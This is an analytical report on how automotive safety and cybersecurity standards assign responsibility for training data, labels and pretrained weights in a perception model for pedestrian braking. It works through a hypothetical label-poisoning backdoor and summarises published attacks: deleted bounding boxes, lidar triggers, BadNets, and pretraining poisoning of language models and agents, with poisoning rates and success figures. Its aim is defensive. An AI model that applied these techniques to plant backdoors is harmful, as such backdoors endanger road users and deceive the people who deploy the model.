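Warnings can also fail to reach companies higher in the supply chain. If the contractor notices a strange login, it will check whether any footage has left its servers. If none has, its agreement doesn't require it to report the login. Even if it told the software company anyway, that company would have to decide whether the login affected a digital signature or a known vulnerability, and could reasonably conclude that it affected neither.

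Sii Poland recommends that the Tier 1 keep its agreements with the carmaker and the Tier 2 suppliers consistent, and ask the Tier 2 suppliers for evidence early. The Tier 1 has good reason to do this, because the carmaker will hold it accountable even for work that is a Tier 2's responsibility. But the Tier 1 has to know what evidence to ask for, and the contractor is one level below the Tier 2.

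Sii Poland describes an alternative in which all the companies sign a single project document with a separate page for each pair. In the example, the carmaker could read the second and third pages and see that the labels had disappeared. However, the software company would have to disclose its contractor and some of its working methods. *Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain*, a paper published by SAE, favours more cooperation of this sort, including joint development frameworks and standardised reporting, on the grounds that siloed approaches are inadequate for risks that involve several parties.

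### Components built without a customer in view

ISO/SAE 21434 also allows for components built out of context, which the supplier has often finished before the customer is involved. The standard's example is a processing unit built to assumed security requirements for use in different systems.

NXP argues that CIAs and DIAs add little value for most semiconductors, which are generic products for many uses. The agreements suit projects in which the supplier and customer work together during development. Customers tend to insist on their own templates, so the supplier has to record the same content again for each customer. They may also add requirements, such as their own coding rules, after development has ended, when changing the product may be impossible or too expensive.

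NXP has an interest in signing fewer agreements, but its argument applies well to an off-the-shelf perception model. If the software company collected and labelled its data two years ago, a matrix that now assigns the vetting of labellers to the supplier can't change whether the labelling contractor vetted them before they drew the bounding boxes.

Whoever integrates a component inherits its cybersecurity risks, according to Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, an extract from a book on automotive security. The integrator, here the customer, therefore has to find the gaps between the component and the standard, and assess whether the component can meet the security requirements allocated to it. Under the VDA QMC model, deliverables without support, such as open-source software, don't need an interface agreement, but the customer's own risk management may cover suppliers'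 deliverables. The open project's pretrained weights would count as a deliverable without support.

The two positions concern different parts of the agreement. NXP is right that dividing finished development work achieves little. But the Tier 1 still needs to know how the supplier made the model, to judge the risk it is inheriting, and it needs a promise that the supplier will report any tampering it discovers later. A supplier could explain how it made the model in a standard disclosure for all its customers, which would also address NXP's complaint about repetition. The promise to report tampering has to remain in force for as long as the model is in cars, and NXP expects that suppliers may have to charge for such long support.

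### A malicious cause with a safety effect

The CIA and the DIA share many topics, but only the DIA covers safety validation and the customer's right to send an auditor. Wilson's seven elements do not include that right, although the VDA template has the supplier share its organisational audit report and its cybersecurity assessment report in summary.

Both agreements could omit the umbrella backdoor without anyone making an obvious mistake, because each engineer relies on the other agreement to cover it. The safety engineer who drafts the DIA notes that the CIA covers deliberate attacks. The security engineer who drafts the CIA lists the camera's network connections, cryptographic keys and update mechanism, and leaves label quality to the safety team. The labelling tool is an office system outside the vehicle, so both engineers may assume that the IT department looks after it.

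The VDA QMC model similarly places machine-learning data management among the general supporting processes, outside the cybersecurity group. An assessor working through the cybersecurity processes could ask about tampered data under risk management, but would not automatically examine how the company handles its labels.

ISO/SAE 21434 partly addresses this gap by requiring each organisation to set up and maintain communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines. A note lists functional safety and information technology security among those disciplines, and the suggested exchanges include information about threat scenarios and hazards. If the two engineers at the software company compared the subjects each had left to the other, they would probably find the gap. But the requirement covers channels within one organisation, so it does not oblige the Tier 1 and the software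 company to compare their cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) with their development interface agreement (DIA).

A joint row in both agreements would be more reliable. It should name exactly what the companies are protecting, for example all labels for the pedestrian model from the first box an annotator draws until training ends. It should also record the threat, that someone deliberately alters the labels, and the hazard, that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. With both in the same row, neither engineer can dismiss the problem as the other's subject.

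The software company could then be responsible for getting the labelling tool's edit history and checking deleted boxes against it. The Tier 1's cybersecurity manager would approve the controls on who can edit labels, and its safety manager would approve the analysis of how missing pedestrian labels would affect the braking function. The row has to list these approvals separately, or each manager could again rely on the other. If anyone finds changes the software company can't explain, both managers should hear about it before the company trains or releases another model.

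### The second edition

The 2021 edition is still current. In the presentation *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), the working group's co-convener, expected development of the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The working group had postponed it to finish two companion documents, one on assurance levels and attack feasibility and the other on cybersecurity verification and validation. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, reported in December 2025 that both were approaching a ballot, and BSI now lists the verification and validation document as published. The newest forecast for the second edition, made in July 2026 by the consultancy Omnex, is publication in the second quarter of 2029. That agrees with Krzeszewski's estimate, but Omnex's date for the ISO 26262 ballot was about a year too late.

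The working group has decided to keep the standard's scope and structure. The new edition will not include systems outside the vehicle, but will clarify how they relate to it and refer to other standards that apply. The labelling tool will therefore probably remain out of scope, but if the new edition refers to a suitable standard, the Tier 1 could cite that standard in its CIA.

Krzeszewski lists other plans that could help more directly: a new "generic component" concept, guidance for out-of-context work when a company has only partial information, and guidance on performing a TARA from the supplier's viewpoint. The last might encourage companies like the one in the example to analyse threats to their own training data.

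SAE also has task forces on how companies exchange TARA information along the supply chain and on bills of materials, which list a product's parts. Their results may go into the second edition. A bill of materials that listed datasets, annotation contractors and pretrained weights would let the carmaker see whose work went into the model, including companies it has no agreement with.

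## Do dataset vendors, annotators and model providers count as suppliers?

A bill of materials could show the carmaker that an annotation contractor worked on the braking system, but it would not oblige the contractor to do anything. The two standards place duties on other companies through interface agreements, and a customer needs one only with a supplier of something relevant to safety or security. Neither standard has a category for datasets, labels or pretrained weights, so companies have to fit them into categories written for electronics and conventional software. The category they choose determines who has to protect the labels.

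| Category | Best fit in the braking example | Who owes the duties | Does the outside company sign an interface agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The finished perception model, perhaps also the pretrained weights inside it | The supplier and its customer, as they agree | Yes |
| Software tool | The labelling tool | The company that uses the tool | No |
| Off-the-shelf part | Footage sold from a catalogue | The company that integrates it | Usually not |
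| Input to the supplier's own work | Labels made to order | The software company | No |

The table gives the most natural reading of each category, but a customer and supplier could agree on another one.

### Components and tools

Both standards define a component as a separable part of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, which includes the finished perception model. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives the trained model as an example of an AI element within the vehicle. The software company is therefore a supplier in the full sense, and the Tier 1 should have both interface agreements with it unless the company sells the model off the shelf.

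An annotation contractor arguably counts as a supplier even though its labels never reach the car. Source code doesn't reach the car either, because a compiler turns it into machine code, yet a firm that wrote part of the braking software under a subcontract would clearly be a supplier. Training turns labels into weights in much the same way. The comparison doesn't extend to testing, though. Engineers can give one function in the source code its own safety requirement and test it separately, but no weight belongs to a particular label, so nobody can test the contractor's share of the finished model by itself.

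If the companies accepted the comparison anyway, the contractor would sign a development interface agreement (DIA) and a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) with the software company. The contractor would have to appoint a safety manager and let the software company's auditor assess it. This would bring the labelling tool under a safety agreement, but it would be costly for a contractor that pays too little to attract specialists.

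The case for treating pretrained weights as a component is stronger, because part of the open project's file may end up running in the car. Fine-tuning may change many of the weights only slightly, and engineers sometimes freeze a model's early layers, which leaves the weights in those layers exactly as downloaded.

A software tool is a program that engineers use to develop the product. ISO 26262 requires the company using a tool to judge whether a fault in it could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely someone is to notice. If the risk is too high, the company must qualify the tool, for instance by testing it or by examining how its maker developed it.

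The labelling tool fits this description, but the contractor's workers do not. The evaluation also covers only faults in the tool, so it does not catch an intruder who uses a stolen login to delete a box while the tool works as designed. The duty in ISO/SAE 21434 is more useful here because it covers any tool that can influence a component's cybersecurity, whether or not the tool malfunctions. In both cases the contractor runs the tool, so if the contractor is not a supplier, the software company has to assess a program on someone else's servers.

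Some labelling tools are trained models. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2025) describes how the industry uses models to propose labels and other automated methods to look for mistakes in them. It cites a reduction in manual effort of up to 33–36% from general image models such as SAM2. A downloaded model that draws boxes is a tool, but the same file would be closer to a component if the software company fine-tuned it and put it in the car. A backdoor could do damage in either role. A backdoored labelling tool could, for example, leave out the box around everyone with a yellow umbrella, without an intruder having to log in. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in tools for developing AI models, but ISO states that the document has no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods.

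### Off-the-shelf parts and inputs

The dataset vendor sells the same footage to many customers, so the footage fits the description "off the shelf". The software company would then have the duties of an integrator. It would have to collect whatever documentation exists, decide whether the footage suits a braking system, and fill any gaps itself. The vendor would owe only what the data licence requires. However, the DIA exemption for off-the-shelf software applies to software components, and it is unclear whether video footage counts as software. A vendor that wanted the exemption would first have to argue that its footage is a component.

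Labels made to order don't fit this category, because the contractor draws the boxes to the software company's instructions. A ready-labelled dataset might fit, but it would be riskier to buy, because the buyer would have no say in who could edit the labels and might not learn who made them.

The last category treats footage, labels and weights as inputs to the software company's own work. Most companies would probably classify them this way by default. This classification makes one company answerable for the whole model, so the Tier 1 knows whom to ask, but it leaves the contractor with no duty under either standard.

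General quality management rules such as ISO 9001 still require the software company to control outside services that affect its product. A company that follows these rules will check the contractor's work, for example by having its own staff review a sample of labels. These quality checks are usually meant to catch careless work rather than deliberate poisoning.

The most defensible position on the contractor lies between treating its work as a component and treating it as an input. Drawing boxes to order is development work that the software company has outsourced, as it might outsource testing. ISO 26262 applies its supplier rules to subcontracted development, and that principle does not require the result to be physically in the car. On this view, the contractor should sign an agreement limited to the work it does. The agreement would need rules on access to labels and on keeping their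 edit history, but no duties concerning hardware faults or safety validation. The case for treating the dataset vendor as a supplier is weaker, because the vendor usually finished its work before it knew of the braking system.

### Open weights

Classification matters much less for the open project's weights than for labels, because the software company ends up with the duties under every category. If the weights are a component, the project should sign an interface agreement, but it may be a loose group of volunteers or a research laboratory that has moved on to other work, and it offers the files under a public licence, normally with a disclaimer of warranties. If the weights are a tool, an off-the-shelf part or an input, the duties already belong to the software company.

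The software company may be unable to perform the duties it has inherited. It can check that the file it downloaded matches the one the project published, but that doesn't show whether the project, or somebody whose images the project used, planted a backdoor before publication. To find out, the company would need the training data and a record of the training run. Many projects don't publish these, and no contract entitles the company to ask for them.

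Reusing weights is ordinary even in careful safety work. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector for a self-driving vehicle that starts from weights an earlier project trained for an autonomous truck. The developers reuse the weights because this saves computing costs and the two vehicles meet similar road scenes, and they record their choice of model in a log. In that example, there is presumably a truck company that could sign an agreement. If the weights come from an open project, the log entry might be the only document, so it should at least identify the exact file, its source and the download date.

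A software company that wants a signature has to change where it gets its weights. It could buy them from a model provider that is willing to accept responsibility for them, or train a model from scratch on data it controls. Both cost more than a free download, and the Tier 1 will pay for them through the price of the model.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and a related standard, ISO 21448, to parts of a vehicle that use AI. According to Hawkins, it requires a project team to define a dataset lifecycle, from gathering or creating the data to maintaining it. The team must analyse how shortcomings in the data could make the AI system break a safety requirement, and find their root causes. It must then write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those shortcomings, and link each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

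These steps produce four work products, which would give the umbrella project the rows that a table copied from ISO 26262 lacks.

| Work product | Possible content for the pedestrian model | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset lifecycle | The steps from filming to maintenance of the labelled data | Software company |
| Dataset requirements specification | How many night scenes to include, how to label half-hidden pedestrians | Software company, using the Tier 1's safety requirements |
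| Evidence for the safety analyses | What happens to braking if boxes are missing | Software company and Tier 1 |
| Evidence from each phase | Filming records, label reviews, test results | Dataset vendor, contractor and software company |

The last column applies the requirements to the example. The requirements in Hawkins's summary don't name any company. A typical one is "A dataset lifecycle shall be defined". The evidence from each phase is the hardest to obtain, because some of it is held by companies that may have signed no interface agreement. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on data, testing, safety analysis and operation, but none of its headings mentions suppliers or distributed development. An annex to an August 2024 ISO draft compared ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. It had headings for Part 4 (systems) and Part 6 (software), but none for Part 8, which contains the rules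 on DIAs.

The stated scope does not mention malicious data either. It covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. None of the headings mentions security. This is limited evidence about a 172-page document, which could discuss tampering under another heading. But a supplier that uses the headings as a checklist will not find poisoning on it.

Some of the document's ideas would still help an analyst examine an attack. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties of datasets from ISO/PAS 8800, including integrity, traceability and independence. They recommend examining datasets with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". An analyst who applies "no" to "pedestrian label" will quickly identify a missing bounding box as a possible fault. The analyst might then recommend better instructions and more review if they think a tired annotator missed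 the box, or access controls if they also consider that an intruder could have removed it.

The tests in these two guides, by contrast, are designed to catch accidental errors. In one example, Abbaspour and colleagues require a training and validation set of at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated. An image that has lost the box around one pedestrian but kept the boxes around three cars would presumably pass, because it still has annotations.

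Hawkins has about 52,000 images and checks the labelled boxes by training the labelling staff and reviewing a random sample. If an intruder altered 50 of those images and reviewers looked at 1% of the total, they would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing at least one altered image, and would probably mistake it for a careless error.

Hawkins's more promising precaution is to have people who took no part in development create the dataset for the final verification. If that rule also required a different annotation company, the intruder could not delete boxes from the test labels as well. The test set would still need to include yellow umbrellas to reveal the attack.

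ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in June the same working group began a new project, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A worked example involving several companies would greatly help to show who should produce each work product. Standards outside the car industry do cover poisoning explicitly. ISO/IEC 27090, a 2026 guidance standard on AI security threats, includes data poisoning, according to ISO's description quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. The draft European standard prEN 18282, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, covers manipulated training data and pretrained components. A Tier 1 could cite either document in a CIA, but the parties would still have to agree on who is responsible for each task.

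### Automotive SPICE and the USCAR guideline

Carmakers also judge suppliers with Automotive SPICE, a model for rating how well a company develops software. Version 4.0, which VDA QMC published in late 2023, has four machine-learning engineering processes, for requirements, architecture, training and testing. A supporting process for machine-learning data management covers collecting and processing data, assuring its quality and passing it to those who need it. Its purpose includes maintaining the integrity of the data, which is the closest any of these processes comes to addressing the umbrella attack. An assessor could reasonably ask how the software company would notice an unauthorised change to its labels, but none of the process's practices specifically addresses tampering.

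An assessment rates one organisation's processes, so it doesn't divide work between companies. A separate process for monitoring suppliers covers the software company's relations with others, and in it the customer tracks the supplier's work against their agreement. This process applies to the annotation contractor only if the software company regards it as a supplier. In that case, the assessor can ask to see the agreement and the reviews. Otherwise, the assessor will still see labels arriving from outside and can ask how the company assures their quality.

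Engineers from Ford, General Motors and Stellantis had found the earlier version of Automotive SPICE inadequate for machine learning. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) sets out a guideline for USCAR, the three companies' joint research organisation, on what a supplier of a deep-learning component should disclose to the carmaker. The guideline is voluntary and deliberately light because Li and colleagues considered the field immature.

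The supplier discloses where the data came from, how much it discarded in cleaning, and how it controls versions. For labelling, it describes the format, process, tools and resources, and says whether any of the work was automatic and how it checked the results. It also provides samples and statistics if it doesn't hand over the full dataset. For the model, it states whether it built the network itself or extended a well-known one, and what data the original developers used for pretraining.

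In the braking example, the software company would have to describe the labelling process and disclose that it used pretrained weights. It would not have to identify the exact file it downloaded, and it might not have to name the contractor, since "resources" could mean a company, a number of workers or a budget. A carmaker would still learn much more from these disclosures than from a DIA consisting of a table of work products.

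Li and colleagues assign a few steps to both sides, such as component requirements and monitoring after sale. They assign the rest to the supplier and leave it to the supplier to get information from companies further up the supply chain. Their guideline says the parties must consider adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to fool a finished model, but it does not mention poisoning. A supplier could therefore complete every section honestly without considering whether someone had tampered with the labels.

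### How carmakers and data companies work together

The most detailed account of these relationships, by Heyn and colleagues, is more than four years old. They interviewed 19 people in seven group sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, then presented the results to a workshop of 25 practitioners, five of whom they had already interviewed. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) also draws on seven group interviews with 19 experts from five companies. These are apparently the same interviews, so its findings do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

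The participants found it hard to say in advance what data they needed. One described writing documents specifying the quantity and distribution of the data to collect. Another said nobody could know which classes of object a future project would need. The participants had no agreed measure of variety, so they could not tell, for example, when they had filmed enough different kinds of children.

Responsibility for label quality was equally unsettled. A participant from a vision-systems team said that carmakers pushed suppliers for better-defined quality measures, which the suppliers found very hard to develop. Another was unsure how anyone could check that labels met the quality a customer had asked for. The most common complaint was inconsistent labelling. Hundreds of annotators read the same instructions differently, and one type of object got different classes in different images. In such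 a project, it is hard to tell whether a strange label is the annotator's mistake or the customer's, and responsibility for a malicious label would be just as hard to assign.

Many workshop participants wanted a looser relationship than the usual one between buyer and seller. One said that a carmaker could no longer specify what it wanted and pick the cheapest of five bidders. Another pointed out that a carmaker normally sees a supplier's development details only in joint reviews on the supplier's premises, because those details are intellectual property. When participants voted on the business side of the problem, tools got 22% of the 46 votes, transparency 20% and contracts 7%.

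This preference is awkward for interface agreements, which work best when the parties can list their activities early. Heyn and colleagues advise carmakers to avoid conventional purchasing processes for such projects and to accept that a data specification grows in stages. But security requirements for labels change much less than requirements for their content. The parties could agree at the start that only named people can delete a bounding box, and leave the rest open, including the definition of a pedestrian, which the software company may rewrite every month.

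By late 2025, researchers were treating labelling instructions as formal requirements. Saeeda and colleagues held 19 interviews, 14 of them at six companies that included a carmaker and suppliers at both tiers. Teams had become more systematic, but their instructions often still lacked an owner and a process for assessing changes. One participant could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem, and reported that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of a project's laser-scan labels. Supervisors sometimes changed an annotator's label because they read the instructions differently.

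These problems arose without an attacker, but they would all help one. Where labels disappear through version conflicts and supervisors overrule annotators, a few deliberately deleted boxes would look routine. Because the history is missing, the software company also couldn't find out later who had deleted them. Saeeda and colleagues recommend strict access controls to protect people's privacy. The same controls could protect the labels if they restricted who can change the data as well as who can see it.

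*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that resembles a small interface agreement for labelling. The customer and the annotation company fill it in before work on a dataset starts. Its six fields cover the model's purpose, its operating conditions, legal and ethical limits, tools and handover, quality checks, and control of the instructions. The last field records who owns the instructions and how changes reach the annotators. A sample entry for quality checks is a weekly audit of 10% of the labels.

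Peng and colleagues tried the card on an automotive perception case and compared it with the 18 known types of labelling error. They call the evaluation preliminary. The card directly addresses the confusion over ownership, and an annotation company might sign it more readily than a full DIA. None of its six fields covers tampering, but the field for tools and handover could include a rule on who can edit labels.

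None of these studies reports a question or a finding about malicious labelling. This is little evidence of how often it happens, because people who are asked about vague instructions and tight budgets will talk about those. But the best evidence on how carmakers and annotation companies work together therefore cannot show whether any of these companies guards against a deliberate attack.

### How far each company can see

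*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its suppliers' suppliers. The carmaker may see only as far as the Tier 1, or as far as the software company if the Tier 1 has named it. The software company can see the contractor but perhaps not the subcontracted workers who drew some of the boxes.

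The contractor, in turn, may know only that its customer wants boxes around pedestrians. One of Saeeda and colleagues' participants said that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things. A company can hardly accept the duties of a safety supplier if nobody has told it that its labels will help train a system that controls a car's brakes. The software company would have to disclose the purpose of the work before asking the contractor to accept them, and its own customer's confidentiality terms might forbid that.

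Public information can help a company see a little more of its supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* uses a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, covering about 9,700 organisations. It counts an organisation as upstream if its inputs materially enable another's AI work, whether or not the two have a contract. By that definition, the dataset vendor, the contractor and the open project are all part of the car's supply chain.

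A carmaker could search the map for a software company's announced partners and ask the Tier 1 about any it didn't recognise, but the search would probably miss the contractor. The researchers started from 36 large developers of general-purpose models, and their coverage is densest around those. A small annotation company that works for a Tier 2 supplier under a private contract may never have appeared in a press release, so finding nothing would not show that the software company does its own labelling.

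## Which supplier can prevent poisoning?

No company in the braking example can prevent poisoning by itself. Each controls who can change its own part of the material, but can only inspect what it receives from the companies before it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes it as impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and pretrained models it uses. The report also concludes that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor from a finished model, which makes keeping one out more important.

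| Step | What an attacker needs access to | Who controls that access | What only that company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The recordings, or the streets in them | Dataset vendor, for the recordings only | Vet camera crews, sign recordings in the car, vary routes |
| Annotation | An account that can change many labels | Annotation contractor | Vet workers, separate drawing from approval, log edits |
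| Pretrained weights | The project's training data or download page | Open project | Choose data sources, sign releases |
| Further training | The combined dataset or the training computers | Software company | Isolate training, order a second set of labels |
| Integration | The code and settings around the model | Tier 1, then carmaker | Sign the complete package, require two approvals |

The measures in the last column come from applying ordinary security practice to the example. The experiments below mostly measure how well attacks work, so they are only indirect evidence that these measures would stop an attack.

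### Collection

An attacker at this step changes what the sensors record and leaves the labels alone. Parsons and Li (2026) tried this on lidar in *Mirage*. They designed a cluster of 250 points that resembled a small object attached to a car, and added it to some of the cars in a public driving dataset, keeping the correct "car" labels. They then trained PointPillars, a widely used detector, with 0.5% of the data altered. When the same cluster appeared on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector mistook them for cars in 73% of cases. The attack sometimes made the detector miss them altogether.

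Parsons and Li added the points to recorded scenes by computer, and they leave open whether a real object would have the same effect. If it did, an attacker could poison the data without breaking into the dataset vendor, by parking a car fitted with such an object on a street where the vendor films. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, treats this kind of attack as a separate threat, in which the attacker tampers with the place the data comes from without touching the dataset.

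The vendor cannot control a public street, but it can avoid announcing its routes and limit how many scenes come from any one place. Staff who review the footage might notice a strange object, but a trigger may not look strange. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to make triggers that blend into the road scene. Across four lane-detection models, their attack had an average success rate 10.87% higher than that of earlier methods, most of which used conspicuous triggers.

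It is easier to stop someone inside the vendor who edits the recordings after the drive. If the computer in the filming car signs each recording as it is made, any later change invalidates the signature. Only the vendor can arrange this, because by the time the software company receives the footage there may be no untouched original to compare it with.

### Annotation

Parsons and Li regard label tampering as unrealistic because companies either review outside labels or tightly control their own labelling. That reasonably describes a careful company, but it doesn't fit the braking example, where the intruder at the contractor can change only the labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that companies widely regard outsourced labelling as safe because they assume an attacker would also have to alter the images, but it shows that wrong labels alone can plant backdoors.

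Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, did the same with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They changed 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels (2%). The finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of the test pictures with the trigger, a faint wave pattern that appeared in none of the training pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.8%.

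In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels and reached 99.7%. When the trigger was instead a small patch in the corner of the picture, they reached only 32.4%, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The attack therefore works, but its success can depend heavily on details of the set-up. The wave pattern covers almost the whole picture, so a person standing at the kerb could not produce it.

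#### An umbrella experiment

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in *CIS-BA* that closely resembles the running example. Its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. They assumed an attacker who can change labels but cannot influence the pictures or the training, as when a company outsources only its annotation. From 118,287 everyday photographs, they selected 1,779 that showed such a person. In one version of the attack they deleted the person's bounding box, and in another they relabelled the person as a stop sign.

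They then tested the trained detectors on nine phone videos totaling 17,100 frames, shot in different light and from different angles. Both versions succeeded more than 98% of the time when the view of the person and umbrella was steady, and success stayed above 95% when the person and umbrella moved relative to each other.

The camera was between 1 and 17 metres from the person. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 17 metres in about 1.2 seconds, so an automatic braking system would have to recognise a pedestrian from further away. Whether the backdoor works beyond 17 metres is unknown.

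The attack worked only if the attacker altered more than 0.9% of the images, or about 1,065 photographs in this dataset. An attacker who controls only the labels can't add pictures, so the trigger must already be common enough in the footage. A yellow umbrella is therefore harder to use as a trigger than umbrellas in general. A rare trigger is less likely to appear in a test, but it also gives the attacker fewer boxes to delete.

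The threshold also affects how much error a customer should tolerate. Suppose the software company accepts a delivery if no more than 1% of the images contain a mistake. An attack on the scale that Zhao and colleagues needed could fit within that allowance if the contractor's honest workers made almost no mistakes.

#### What the contractor can do

Zhao and colleagues searched the whole dataset for suitable photographs. A subcontracted worker who receives a random 1% of the frames would see only about 18 of the 1,779 suitable ones. The contractor can therefore make it much harder for one dishonest worker to carry out the attack by assigning frames at random and not letting workers search for particular objects. The software company doesn't control which worker gets which frame.

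Random assignment doesn't protect against an intruder with an administrator's login. To guard against such an intruder, the contractor needs separation of duties, so that nobody can both delete a box and approve the deletion. It should also send the edit log to a system that the labelling tool's administrators can't alter, because an intruder who can erase the log can hide the deletions.

Duplicate labelling also makes tampering harder. If two workers label the same frame independently and a third settles any differences, one person can't leave a pedestrian out of the labels without someone noticing. This protection ends when the contractor merges the two sets, because an administrator could still edit the merged version. The contractor should therefore sign the labels as soon as the comparison is finished. Alternatively, the software company could send the same frames to two contractors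 and compare the results itself. An intruder would then have to get into both contractors' systems.

### Pretrained weights

The stop-sign demonstration that Cinà and colleagues describe comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It is the classic example of a backdoor that remains after the customer trains the model further.

Gu and colleagues first trained traffic-sign detectors on a dataset of 8,612 American images, some of which they had altered. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the trigger, the detectors labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on unaltered images. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near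 their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then played the part of a customer who downloads the American detector and retrains it on clean images of Swedish signs.

| Swedish detector | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on honest weights | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on backdoored weights | 74.9% | 61.6% |
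| Built on backdoored weights that the attacker had strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The second detector did slightly better on ordinary signs than the unpoisoned one, so the customer would have had no reason to complain. But the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points, even though the Swedish training images were clean. The strengthened version did more damage but was less accurate on ordinary signs.

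Gu and colleagues measured a general loss of accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether a specific confusion, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, would have survived retraining. They also retrained only the last layers of the network and left the earlier ones as downloaded. This was common practice, but a software company that retrains every layer might weaken a backdoor more.

#### Signed releases and poisoned sources

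Gu and colleagues also examined the most popular download site for such models at the time. Of the 39 models listed, 22 had no checksum, a short code calculated from a file that lets users detect whether the file has changed. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match the download, probably because its author had forgotten to update it. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended that download sites require digital signatures, which only the project that publishes the weights can provide.

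A signature offers no protection if the project trained on poisoned data, and an outsider may be able to poison that data without breaking into the project's computers. Many general models learn from material on the public web, so the attacker only has to publish something the project will collect.

Poisoning can require very little material, at least for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Yet 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents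 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up that shares some of the earlier study's authors. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then put the models through three further stages of clean training to produce agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in ordinary use. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test request that contained the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the model issued the attacker's command at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

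The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a string of unusual characters. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than the earlier study, roughly 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 420,000. But they found some successful attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

Only the open project can decide which websites to collect from, keep a fixed copy of what it collected, and leave out sources that anyone can edit. The software company can decline to use a project that does none of this.

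### Further training

An attacker at the software company can alter pictures and labels together, which allows attacks that are harder to notice than a deleted box.

For example, *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) made the boxes around some cars in the training data slightly smaller. It targeted a camera-only driver-assistance design that judges distance largely from the size of the box, so a smaller box makes the car ahead seem further away. The attack poisoned 4% of the training examples, used a patch pasted onto the affected cars as the trigger, and succeeded in 96% of cases. The average error in distance rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, which could delay or prevent a collision warning. Every car still had a box and the right label, so a reviewer looking for missing pedestrians or wrong classes would have found nothing.

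A poisoned model can also cause errors in another model that was trained on clean data. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisons a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of a road scene. A separate driving module uses that prediction to choose the car's path. In 5% of the world model's roughly 28,000 training clips, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames but not the next four. The model learned to predict that the rider would disappear. In 86.2% of the trigger tests, it predicted a road without the rider and the driving module kept going when it should have slowed or stopped.

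Shuai and colleagues trained the driving module only on clean data. A Tier 1 could therefore train its own planning software carefully and still inherit a backdoor from the supplier's perception model it builds on. Its acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor, since the poisoned model performed about as well as a clean one when no yellow rider was present.

To prevent such attacks, the software company should train on computers that are not connected to the internet and accept only approved files. It can record a checksum of the labels when the contractor delivers them and check it again just before training to detect any changes. The person who prepares the dataset should not also start the training or release the finished model. An insider would then need a colleague to help or to overlook the change.

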